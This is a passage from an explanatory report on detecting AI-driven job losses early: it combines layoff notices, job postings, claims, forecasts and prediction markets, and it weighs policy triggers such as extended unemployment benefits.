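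The projections are more useful as a record of what officials expected. A 5 percent fall in customer service jobs over ten years is about half a percent a year. If all those jobs were lost in one year, the fall would far exceed the Bureau's projection, and analysts would have good reason to investigate whether AI was the cause.

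## Combining the signals into one warning

Layoff notices, job postings and occupational data also respond to causes other than AI, so a forecaster has to read them together to warn of job loss from AI. Researchers and forecasting platforms have already built parts of a system for doing this.

### Trackers that already exist

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* comes closest to a monthly warning. It tracks employment in ADP's payroll data by age and AI exposure, with separate charts for occupations such as software developers and home health aides. ADP's chief economist, Nela Richardson, calls it a near real-time monitoring tool in *Taking the guesswork out of AI prognostications*.

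The dashboard, last updated on October 21, 2026, also compares men and women aged 22 to 25. Over the past year, women's employment fell by 5.4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and men's by 3.1 percent. But women's employment also fell by 3.6 percent in the least exposed fifth, where AI is an unlikely cause, while men's grew by 1.1 percent. The gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 1.8 points for women and 4.2 points for men. An analyst who looked only at the most exposed jobs would conclude that AI was hurting women more.

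The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes these figures as correlations and doesn't convert them into a probability. A companion project, the Transformation Tracker, grades its evidence by fixed rules. As of May 2026, the Lab had found strong evidence of transformation in two of 12 national indicators, mild evidence in three and none in seven. But the tracker is designed to detect explosive economic growth driven by AI, not job loss. One of the two indicators with strong evidence is capital's share of income, which was rising long before generative AI.

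The closest central bank equivalent is Krolikowski and Lunsford's layoff notice series, but it covers layoffs for any reason and is not an official Cleveland Fed product.

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* publishes forecasts instead of current data. Anyone can contribute, and five professional forecasters also explain their reasoning. The table gives the median forecasts listed on December 5, 2026, with the middle half of each forecast's distribution in parentheses.

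| Forecast | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employment relative to 2025 | 0% (−2.3 to +1.8) | −0.9% (−6.2 to +3.2) | −2.2% (−11.3 to +4.5) |
| The same, if GDP growth is positive | Not asked | −0.4% (−5.5 to +4.1) | −1.2% (−10.0 to +5.2) |
| The same, if AI stagnates on benchmarks | Not asked | +0.9% (−3.4 to +4.9) | +0.7% (−5.2 to +6.0) |
| Software developers relative to 2025 | −1.4% (−6.5 to +2.5) | −6.7% (−21.9 to +5.3) | −10.4% (−31.8 to +4.9) |
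| Unemployment rate of new graduates | 7.9% (6.0 to 10.1) | 9.5% (7.1 to 11.7) | 10.5% (7.9 to 13.6) |

The main employment question doesn't mention AI, and Metaculus acknowledges that other factors also affect the answers. The conditional questions help to isolate AI's effect. For 2035, forecasters expect employment to be 2.9 points higher if AI stagnates than in their overall forecast. That difference is a rough measure of how much they think further AI progress will reduce employment. It may be too low, because the overall forecast already allows for some chance of stagnation. The two forecasts also come from groups of 61 and 48 forecasters, which may only partly overlap.

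Metaculus will use the government's annual employment figures to settle the occupational questions, so the 2027 answers should arrive around spring 2028, but the forecasts can change within a day. A sudden drop in the developer forecast would be worth investigating, though forecasters read the same payroll studies and layoff news as everyone else.

### How questions about AI layoffs resolve

On prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 69 cents implies a probability of about 69 percent. In early June 2026, a contract on the exchange Kalshi that would pay if AI was the top reason for job cuts in May traded at that price. ClearMarket's *Will AI be the #1 reason for job cuts in May?* reproduces the rules. The contract resolves according to Challenger's table of reasons as first published, even if Challenger later corrects it. If Challenger publishes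 no reasons that month, the contract resolves to No, even if AI caused most of the cuts.

That contract at least depends on what employers say about AI, but the most popular one counts layoffs from any cause. *A Tech Layoff 'Fear Gauge'* (Chepkova, 2026) reported in April that traders had bet more than $30 million on whether tech layoffs would be higher in 2026 than in 2025, and that they were using the price as a signal of how AI was changing the workforce. The contract resolves Yes if JOLTS records more than 447,000 layoffs in the information sector. The sector has already passed that threshold without generative AI. It had 451,000 layoffs in 2022, according to BLS, and ChatGPT came out only in November of that year.

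The contract also shows why a forecaster should save the original data. Kalshi first listed it with a threshold of 494,000, according to ClearMarket's *Will there be more tech layoffs in 2026 than in 2025?* (2026). Kalshi's correction notice uses a cutoff of March 13, 2026, the day BLS published its revised total of 447,000, so 494,000 may have been the total before revision. A version on Crypto.com, *More tech layoffs in 2026 than in 2025?*, still uses 494,000. A final count of 470,000 would therefore resolve the contract as Yes on Kalshi but No on Crypto.com.

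| Question | What settles it | Does AI have to be the cause? | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI the top reason for May's job cuts? (Kalshi) | Challenger's table of reasons | Yes, according to employers | Ignored |
| More tech layoffs in 2026? (Kalshi) | JOLTS, information sector, over 447,000 | No | Rule not specified |
| More tech layoffs in 2026? (Crypto.com) | JOLTS, information sector, over 494,000 | No | Counted until settlement |
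| Tech layoffs up in early 2026? (Polymarket) | JOLTS, information sector, first quarter | No | Ignored once March's figure is out |
| More white-collar layoffs in 2026? (Kalshi) | JOLTS, professional and business services, over 5,497,000 | No | Rule not specified |
| When will 2026 job cuts reach 800,000? (Good Judgment Open) | Challenger's total | No | Rule not specified |

Polymarket's rules come from Struct's *Tech layoffs up or down in Q1 2026*, and the white-collar contract comes from ClearMarket's *Will there be more white-collar layoffs in 2026 than in 2025?*. That contract uses "white-collar" loosely for professional and business services, a sector that also includes cleaners and temporary warehouse staff. Layoffs in that sector rose by 744,000 in 2025, but hires also rose by 483,000, which looks more like faster turnover than automation. The last row is Good Judgment Open's *In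 which month will year-to-date job cuts announced by US-based employers* (2025). Employers had announced 692,510 cuts by the end of November, so they would have to announce more than 107,000 in December for the total to reach 800,000.

Prediction-market contracts on monthly layoff rates are partly bets on sampling error. Kalshi's *Tech layoffs up in December 2025?* (2026) was a bet on whether the information sector's layoff rate would exceed 1.7 percent, and it resolved to No. But a monthly change in that rate has to reach about 0.7 percentage points to be statistically significant.

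### What each cause would do to the records

A better approach is to predict in advance how each cause of job loss should affect several records. The table below gives these predictions, which are based on how each record works.

| Record | AI layoffs | AI hiring freeze | Ordinary recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff notices | Rise at employers with many exposed jobs | Little change | Rise across most industries and states |
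| Job postings | Fall in exposed occupations | Fall in exposed occupations, especially below senior level | Fall in nearly all occupations |
| Unemployment claims | Rise in exposed occupations | Little change | Rise widely, including in construction and manufacturing |
| Youth employment | Falls in exposed occupations, and older workers' employment falls too | Falls in exposed occupations while older workers' employment holds up | Falls in most occupations |

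Unemployment claims are the best way to tell AI layoffs from an AI hiring freeze, because only the layoffs would raise them much. An analyst can check for a recession by looking at jobs with little AI exposure. If construction workers and cooks are also losing work, AI is unlikely to be the main cause.

At the end of 2026, the records did not exactly match any of the columns. Claims were very low and young workers had lost ground in exposed occupations, as expected in an AI hiring freeze. But openings in finance and professional services had risen in October, and postings for software developers had been growing.

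The low-hire, low-fire market is harder than a recession to distinguish from an AI hiring freeze. In January 2026 the layoff rate was 1.0 percent, and the share of workers resigning each month had been at or below 2.0 percent for seven months, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). When fewer people resign, employers have fewer vacancies to fill, so postings and hires fall even if no employer has automated anything. Between 2022 and 2025, annual hires fell by 13.9 million and annual resignations by 12.5 million. The drop in hiring also reduces resignations, because people tend to stay in their jobs when there are few openings elsewhere.

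An analyst can allow for this by comparing hires with departures:

replacement rate = hires ÷ total separations

At Larkfield's support desk, the replacement rate after the layoffs was 0 ÷ 24, or zero. The national rate fell from 1.06 in 2022 to 1.00 in 2025, but the declines by sector don't consistently match AI exposure. The rate fell from 1.10 to 0.94 in the information sector, as an AI hiring freeze would produce. It also fell from 1.07 to 0.97 in manufacturing, where exposure is low, and only from 1.07 to 1.00 in financial activities, where exposure is high. The rate would be far more useful by occupation, but JOLTS doesn't provide that breakdown.

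### How large a signal to expect

Suppose AI causes 500,000 extra layoffs a year. If 1.5 percent of them appear in layoff notices, the usual share for all layoffs, the monthly increase is:

500,000 × 0.015 ÷ 12 = 625 workers

Notices covered about 270,000 workers a year from 2014 to 2019, or 22,500 a month, so 625 would be a rise of 2.8 percent. If the cuts came mainly in mass layoffs at large firms, about 10 percent might appear:

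500,000 × 0.10 ÷ 12 = 4,167 workers

That would be a rise of about 19 percent. Both percentages are measured against the 2014–2019 base and would be smaller against a higher one, such as the near-record count of October 2025.

Would either rise stand out from normal variation? Krolikowski and Lunsford counted about 2,600 notices a year in that period, or 217 a month, with an average of 104 workers each. Even if the economy never changed and every notice were the same size, the number of notices would vary by chance. If employers filed independently of one another, the typical variation would be:

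√217 × 104 ≈ 1,530 workers, or 6.8 percent

The increase of 625 is less than half of that and equals only six average notices. General Motors' Lordstown closure, with 1,600 workers, would have hidden it. Real variation is much larger than 6.8 percent, because notices differ greatly in size and employers often cut jobs at the same time.

A forecaster can average several months to reduce the noise. For an increase to be twice the uncertainty in the average, the number of months has to be about:

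(2 × typical monthly variation ÷ increase)²

If the typical variation is 20 percent, or 4,500 workers, an increase of 4,167 takes about five months to detect, and an increase of 625 takes 207 months, or about 17 years. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the normal level is known and that the noise is unrelated from month to month.

JOLTS covers far more layoffs, but it is a survey, so it has sampling error. The next table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes* (2026), which gives the smallest monthly change that is significant at the 90 percent level.

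| Where the 500,000 layoffs happen | Extra layoffs a month | Average month in 2025 | Smallest significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the whole economy | 41,667 | 1,770,000 | 237,000 |
| All in professional and business services | 41,667 | 458,000 | 115,000 |
| All in the information sector | 41,667 | 37,000 | 20,000 |

Only the last case would be visible in a single month. Revisions are also a problem, because when BLS revised its 2025 national layoff figures in March 2026, the change was larger than 41,667 in six of the 12 months.

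Half a million layoffs a year could go unnoticed in the national totals for a long time. A warning system is much more likely to detect them if it separately tracks occupations or industries exposed to AI, where the same number of layoffs is a larger share of the total.

### What one warning is worth

Even a fairly accurate signal can produce mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI layoffs on this scale will begin in the next year. A signal goes off 70 percent of the time when they are coming and 15 percent of the time when they aren't. In 1,000 such situations:

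- The layoffs come in 100, and the signal goes off in 70 of them.
- The layoffs don't come in 900, and the signal goes off in 135 of them.

The chance that a warning is right is therefore:

70 ÷ (70 + 135) = 34 percent

The warning more than triples the probability of the layoffs, but they probably still won't happen. If there is no warning, the probability falls from 10 percent to about 4 percent (30 ÷ 795).

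Checking the signal every month makes false alarms very likely. If each month has an independent 15 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.85¹², or 86 percent. Requiring the signal to stay on for three months would reduce false alarms, but by less than if the months were independent, because a series that is unusually high one month is often still high the next.

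### When a second signal helps

If a second signal has the same accuracy and its errors are independent of the first signal's, the chance of AI layoffs when both go off is 71 percent. Both go off in 49 of the 100 cases where the layoffs come (100 × 0.7 × 0.7) and in about 20 of the 900 where they don't (900 × 0.15 × 0.15), and 49 ÷ 69 is 71 percent. At the other extreme, if the second signal always goes off with the first, it adds nothing and the chance stays at 34 percent.

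Real signals fall between these extremes, mainly because a downturn affects all of them. When sales fall, employers file more layoff notices and advertise fewer jobs, and more people claim benefits, whether or not their employers use AI. Suppose a fifth of the 1,000 cases happen in downturns, and each signal's false alarm rate is 55 percent in a downturn and 5 percent otherwise, which still averages 15 percent. Suppose also that the two signals' errors are independent within each kind of period.

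| Economy | Cases | Both go off, layoffs come | Both go off, no AI layoffs | Chance that the warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 800 | 39.2 | 1.8 | 96% |
| Downturn | 200 | 9.8 | 54.5 | 15% |
| All | 1,000 | 49.0 | 56.3 | 47% |

The second signal now raises the probability to 47 percent instead of 71. But the same two warnings are almost conclusive in normal times and weak evidence in a downturn. Checking whether workers with little AI exposure are also losing jobs can therefore be more useful than adding another measure of exposed jobs.

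Like downturns, overlapping sources can cause several signals to be wrong together. For example, Indeed and Lightcast count some of the same postings. An analyst who sorts both postings and payrolls with the exposure score by Eloundou and her coauthors will repeat any mistake in that score. A single large employer's plan can also appear in Challenger's count, a layoff notice and forecasters' opinions, and so look like three separate pieces of news.

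### Fixing the rules before looking

A forecaster could combine the records in an assessment on the 25th of each month, when the previous month's notices and claims by occupation should be available. The thresholds below are only illustrations.

| Record | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Layoff notices | Three-month total for a fixed group of states is 20 percent above its average for the past three years |
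| Job postings | New postings in exposed occupations fall by 5 percent in a year relative to other occupations |
| Unemployment claims | Unemployment risk in exposed groups rises by 10 percent in a year relative to other groups |
| Youth employment | Employment at ages 22 to 25 in exposed jobs falls by 3 percent in a year relative to less exposed jobs |
| Downturn check | Unemployment risk in the least exposed groups rises by 10 percent in a year |

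If job postings and youth employment cross their thresholds but unemployment claims and layoff notices don't, the forecaster would report a possible AI hiring freeze. If claims and notices cross theirs as well, the forecaster would report possible AI layoffs. If the downturn check also indicates a downturn, the forecaster would lower the probability sharply in either case.

The forecaster should publish the thresholds, and the exact event they are meant to predict, before seeing the data. Someone who chooses them afterward will nearly always find something alarming. With 20 independent measures that each have a 5 percent chance of giving a false alarm, the chance that at least one will do so is 64 percent.

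To help set the levels, a forecaster could run the whole system on data from 2015 to 2022 and count every warning of AI displacement as false, because generative AI could not have caused a warning before ChatGPT. The claims measure alone might well fail this test, since unemployment risk in exposed occupations started rising in early 2022.

Each threshold must also use only information available on the date being tested. *Using Advance Layoff Notices as a Labor Market Indicator* treats a rise of one standard deviation in the national factor as a sign of a weakening labor market. But it calculated the standard deviation from data for 1996 to 2019, including the 2008–09 recession. A forecaster in 2006 would probably have calculated a smaller one, so a smaller rise would have triggered the warning.

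For the same reason, the forecaster should save every figure as first published. JOLTS showed that hires had fallen by 198,000 between May and June 2025, until the March 2026 revision reduced the fall to 1,000. A test with the revised figures would hide a false alarm that a forecaster could have raised at the time. The Stanford figures can also change, because the Lab moves its five-year sample forward every month and plans to expand and reweight it.

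Krolikowski and Lunsford's archive of past versions is a good model, but it starts on January 26, 2022, and no recession has occurred since then. A forecaster therefore has to rely on reconstructed data from 2008 to estimate how often the warning would give false alarms during a recession.

The last step is to score the forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of:

(forecast probability − outcome)²

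The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. In the example with one signal, a forecaster who ignores the signal and always says 10 percent scores 0.090. One who says 34 percent after a warning and 4 percent otherwise scores 0.075, an improvement of 17 percent. One who instead says 70 percent after a warning, because the signal detects 70 percent of events, scores 0.101, which is worse than ignoring the signal.

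The simple baseline for forecasting a number, such as next year's employment of customer service representatives, is that the recent trend continues. A system that is no more accurate than this baseline adds nothing, even if most of its predictions are in the right direction.

Showing that a system beats the baseline would take years, because twelve monthly forecasts of whether AI layoffs will begin within a year overlap so much that they are closer to one test than to 12. The 70 and 15 percent in the example are invented. No one can yet estimate a real system's detection rate, because the records contain no confirmed wave of AI layoffs to test it on.

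## Deciding what a warning should trigger

A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if the action is cheap. A farmer who covers crops against a possible frost makes the same kind of choice. A government should act if the chance of the job losses is greater than:

cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + net cost of not acting when the losses come)

Suppose a visit to Larkfield would waste $10,000 of staff time if the layoffs never happened, while staying away would cost the 90 workers $1,000 each if they did. The state should go if the chance of layoffs is above 10 percent. A retraining program that would waste $6 million if nobody needed it, and save workers a net $6 million if they did, is worth starting only if the chance that they will need it is above 50 percent. The signal in the earlier example, which is right 34 percent of the time, would justify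 the visit but not the program.

| Action | Evidence needed | Lead time needed | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of acting late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid response visit | One layoff notice, whatever the cause | Weeks | A wasted visit | Workers have already left the site |
| Regional retraining | Several months of local data by occupation | Months | Courses for the wrong jobs | Benefits run out before courses start |
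| Longer benefits | A state or national rise in unemployment | Little, if automatic | Extra spending | Families run out of money |
| New taxes | A lasting national trend | A session of Congress or more | Taxing companies for losses they didn't cause | No money when the need is greatest |
| AI-specific aid | Proof that AI caused the losses | Time to investigate each case | Paying some workers and refusing others in equal need | Help arrives after workers have settled for worse jobs |

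### Sending help to one site

Employers send layoff notices to their state's dislocated worker unit so that the state can help the workers promptly. If a state team visits Larkfield in September and the company then cancels its layoffs, the visit will have wasted a little staff time, but if the team waits until November, it will have to track down 90 people who no longer share a workplace.

The benefit of the notice itself is less certain. Fallick and colleagues describe the American evidence as mixed and mostly old. Notice helped some workers avoid unemployment, but had little effect on how long the others stayed out of work. Estimates of its effect on later wages vary widely. Some of the evidence comes from employers who chose to give notice, who may differ from those who didn't. Fallick and colleagues plan to address this by using the WARN Act's thresholds, which require notice from some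 employers but not from otherwise similar ones.

The foreign evidence is more favorable to longer notice. The economists Cederlöf, Fredriksson, Nekoei and Seim found that its benefits outweighed the lost productivity. But an American study cited by Fallick and colleagues found that the WARN Act can make firms less flexible and hold back innovation. States therefore have good reason to use the notices they already receive, but less reason to require much longer notice.

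### Starting retraining before benefits run out

A regional program needs more than one layoff notice to justify it, because a single employer may cancel its layoffs or its former staff may find work quickly. Suppose Larkfield's state waits for three months of rising unemployment claims from office workers before it pays for courses. The figures for October, November and December would be available by January 20, 2027. If the state then took three months to open the courses, they would start around April 20. A worker dismissed on October 2 who drew 26 weeks of benefits would run out in early April, before the courses began.

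The state could act on layoff notices instead. It would have the totals for August through October by mid-November and could open the courses in February. But notices rarely list occupations, so the state would be more likely to teach the wrong skills. Occupational data can mislead too. A state that steered people away from programming because developer postings fell after 2022 would have seen those postings growing again by mid-2026.

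The three-month figure is an assumption. It is hard to find published estimates of how long a new retraining program takes to enroll its first workers, which weakens the case for starting one as an emergency response. A permanent fund might shorten the wait. Senator Mark Warner has proposed one to pay for retraining and portable training accounts, according to HRCI's *AI Workforce Legislation Introduced* (2026).

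Retraining may also fail to help. In its June economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) calls the evidence on traditional government programs mixed, but says that shorter courses tied to particular employers and industries have raised incomes significantly. If so, a state should find out which local employers are hiring before it chooses courses, which also takes time.

### Longer benefits and the unemployment rate

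On October 23, 2026, Senator Ron Wyden released the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which would lengthen unemployment benefits when the unemployment rate is high. At 8.5 percent unemployment, benefits could last 52 weeks, compared with up to 26 weeks now, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (CBS News, 2026) also describes the bill as doubling benefits to 52 weeks.

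The total could be longer. In the bill's 2025 predecessor, the 52 weeks were extended benefits, which start after regular benefits run out, so a worker could have drawn 78 weeks in all. The steps below come from the Office of Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025), and the lower steps may have changed since. The last column assumes a constant labor force of 171 million.

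| Unemployment rate | Weeks of extended benefits | Additional unemployed people compared with November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 | 2.5 million |
| 6.5% | 26 | 4.2 million |
| 7.5% | 39 | 5.9 million |
| 8.5% | 52 | 7.6 million |

If the unemployment rate triggers longer benefits, the government doesn't have to determine why people lost their jobs. Larkfield's workers would get the same benefits whether they lost their jobs to AI or because a client left. False alarms also matter less, because only people who are still unemployed get the extra weeks. Anthropic cites research showing that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work during the Great Recession and the pandemic. It also cites evidence that people cut their spending sharply when benefits run out, so extending them too late would hurt people who are still out of work.

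But the unemployment rate responds late. Layoff notices surged in October 2008, when unemployment was 6.5 percent, and it didn't reach 8.5 percent until 2009. Slow displacement could take far longer to show up. If AI put 500,000 people out of work every year and none found another job, the rate would rise by about 0.3 percentage points a year. It would take five years to reach 5.5 percent and 15 years to reach 8.5 percent.

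The 2025 bill had a faster trigger for the first 13 weeks, which would have started when the national three-month average unemployment rate was at least 0.5 points above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. That works well in a sudden recession, but an increase of 0.3 points a year would never set it off. The current system has a similar weakness, because one of its triggers requires the share of workers drawing benefits to be at least 20 percent higher than in the same period of each of the previous two years. If AI kept unemployment high for several years, a state could fail that test because the share had stopped rising.

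AI job losses may come quickly, however. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of automation-related job losses happen in the first year of recessions. If AI follows that pattern, a trigger designed for recessions would cover much of the job loss from AI, although it would be even harder to tell which losses AI had caused.

Several other proposals use the unemployment rate:

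- Senator Brian Schatz planned a bill that would set off a government-wide response if unemployment exceeded 5.5 percent for two quarters, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). Agencies would then have to give priority to employment in their decisions, but the response would start at least six months after the rate passed 5.5 percent.
- A House bill would tax AI companies on 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever raised more. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that the rates would rise once unemployment passed 5 percent and the money would pay for new jobs.
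- Anthropic would expand benefits and retraining at about 10 percent unemployment, and consider new taxes and ways of sharing income if the rate exceeded its historical peaks. Anthropic would probably have to pay some of those taxes, so it has an interest in a high threshold.

The House bill would raise taxes on AI companies in any recession, including one caused by high interest rates. That is a mistake if the purpose is to charge them for the jobs they eliminate, but not if it is to raise money from a profitable industry when more people need help.

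Wyden's bill would also create an allowance for job seekers who don't qualify for ordinary unemployment insurance. The 2025 version set it at $250 a week for 26 weeks and included people looking for their first job. The allowance could help graduates whom employers like Larkfield never hired, and nobody would have to prove that AI was the reason.

Supporters of such reforms argue that governments shouldn't wait for better evidence. Evermore (2026) argues in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t* that they can act without knowing the scale or pace of displacement. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* favors reducing the harm of job loss, whatever its cause. This argument is strong for benefits that expand automatically, because they cost little until unemployment rises, but much weaker for programs that depend on predicting which occupations will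 shrink.

Blake thought Wyden's bill was unlikely to get through the Republican-controlled Finance Committee. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so if the bill hasn't passed by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Early warnings could help states prepare even while the unemployment rate controls the payments. According to Anthropic, many states' benefit systems could not handle the volume of pandemic claims and took months to deliver emergency extensions. A rise in layoff notices could prompt a state to test its software and train more claims staff, which would improve its system even if the layoffs never came.

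### Triggers that depend on AI

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds." Those thresholds are hard to define. Challenger's count of job cuts attributed to AI, one possible measure, rose more than 16-fold between October and November 2026, largely because of a few companies' announcements.

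A threshold based on AI exposure would avoid relying on employers' explanations, but the choice of occupations could decide whether anyone gets help. California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) sorts the state's claims by the AI exposure of workers' occupations. It found no statewide rise in claims by workers in exposed occupations from ChatGPT's release through May 2026, so a threshold based on all of those occupations would probably not have been reached. One based only on computing jobs might have been, because Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk had risen for those workers in California.

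Exposure also can't establish what caused a job loss. In Senate testimony, the economist Liya Palagashvili warned against equating task automation with job loss. Palagashvili said the clearest signs of trouble were among workers aged 22 to 25 entering exposed occupations. Many of them can't claim unemployment benefits, so a trigger based on claims would miss the group with the strongest evidence of harm.

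Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* would expand support when layoffs spike, which needs no attribution but also misses unfilled vacancies.

| Trigger | Needs attribution? | Could it detect a hiring freeze? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | No | Yes, if people keep looking for work | Late, especially if losses are gradual |
| Spike in layoffs | No | No | Goes off in any recession |
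| Claims from exposed occupations | Partly | Hardly | Depends on which occupations count |
| Cuts that employers attribute to AI | Yes | Only if employers report unfilled jobs | Employers choose the answer |

Wyden's bill combines general benefits with aid for AI displacement. Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes a Transition Wages program for workers displaced by AI. Blake says the program could pay up to 26 more weeks of support during retraining. If the program requires workers to show that AI took their jobs, Larkfield's 90 workers could face the same dispute over the lost client they would have faced under Trade Adjustment Assistance. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects to OpenAI's proposal because, it argues, limiting aid to industry-specific displacement would repeat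 the trade program's restrictive rules. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* prefers ordinary unemployment insurance, which already exists in every state.

### When money depends on the measure

Employers have more reason to manipulate a record once money depends on it, a problem that economists call Goodhart's law. Suppose a state charged $5,000 for each worker whose layoff the employer attributed to AI. Larkfield would owe $450,000 for its 90 dismissals, or nothing if it cited the lost client. If the charge applied only to layoffs large enough to require federal notice, Larkfield could also split the dismissals into smaller rounds or wait for people to resign.

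The evidence that employers would try to stay below the threshold is indirect but credible. Lawyers told GAO that some employers already space out layoffs to avoid giving notice, and a charge on each layoff would give them another reason to do so. An analyst could check for this under a new rule by comparing the number of layoffs affecting 45 to 49 people with the number affecting 50 to 54, before and after the rule took effect. A sudden surplus just below 50 would suggest that employers were avoiding the threshold.

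Job postings are even easier to change. If employers had to explain every advertised job they left unfilled, some would stop advertising and recruit through people they knew, so postings would fall without any fall in hiring. If employers instead got a tax credit for keeping jobs open, they could leave up advertisements for jobs they never meant to fill.

Workers and states would also have reasons to adjust the occupations they report. A former Larkfield employee who answered calls and processed claims could truthfully give either job as their occupation, and would naturally choose the one that qualified for more help. A state could get more federal money by assigning doubtful cases to exposed occupations.

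The unemployment rate is much harder to manipulate because it comes from a sample of households, and no single employer can move it. Governments could therefore use it to control payments and keep the more detailed records for research. Notices and postings would remain more reliable if nobody gained or lost money when they changed.

### What Congress has proposed and which data to buy

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI policy research organization GovAI, reviews six bills introduced between March 15, 2025, and March 15, 2026. The Clarity Act would require employers to report AI-related layoffs, and the AI Workforce PREPARE Act would improve federal data and forecasts. The other four are the Workforce of the Future Act, the AI Workforce Training Act, the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act and the Economy of the Future Commission Act.

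GovAI describes concern about AI and jobs as bipartisan, but not all of the bills have sponsors from both parties. FedScoop's *Amid AI boom, Senate Democrats eye agency-led push to protect workers* describes what appears to be the Workforce of the Future Act, and all three senators it names are Democrats.

The six bills mainly aim to collect better data and support training. GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers likely to lose their jobs. It also questions whether pilot programs, grants and tax credits could grow fast enough if AI's effects came quickly. It recommends adding stronger unemployment insurance and policies that can expand as the harm grows. Wyden's bill, released seven months after the period GovAI covers, tries to do both.

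Studying the problem first would also take time. The commission bill would allow up to 13 months for a report with legislative recommendations, according to MeriTalk, and Congress would then have to pass them.

Some of the data reforms would be quick and cheap because the records already exist. The table ranks them from cheapest to most expensive. Only the prizes have a published cost, which Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) reports as $7 million over five fiscal years. The rest of the ranking is a judgment based on how much new information employers and states would have to supply.

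| Reform | Gap it would help close | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| One federal file of all layoff notices | States' different formats and schedules | Layoffs that need no notice |
| Prizes for measuring which tasks AI can automate | Exposure scores that go out of date | Whether employers actually cut jobs |
| Monthly claims by detailed occupation | The 22 broad groups in federal reports | People who can't claim benefits |
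| AI questions in existing federal surveys | Poor data on how employers use AI | Effects too small for the sample |
| A new Mass Layoff Statistics program | Large layoffs without notices, and their reasons | Unfilled vacancies |
| Occupation in every state's wage records | Jobs lost as people leave | Recent changes, because employers file quarterly |
| Wage records linked to each employer's AI use | Attribution | Companies that hire less because they expect to use AI later |

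A federal file of layoff notices would give rapid response teams and forecasters the most help per dollar. It would do almost nothing to establish whether AI caused the layoffs, which is the hardest question to answer and probably the most expensive.

The survey questions would be a useful start. At a July hearing, Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper promoted their bill to add them, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Aims to Map AI's Impact on US Workforce* reports that Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, asked for common definitions of AI adoption. Without such definitions, an insurer whose staff use a chatbot to draft letters could give the same answer as one that has replaced most of its support desk.
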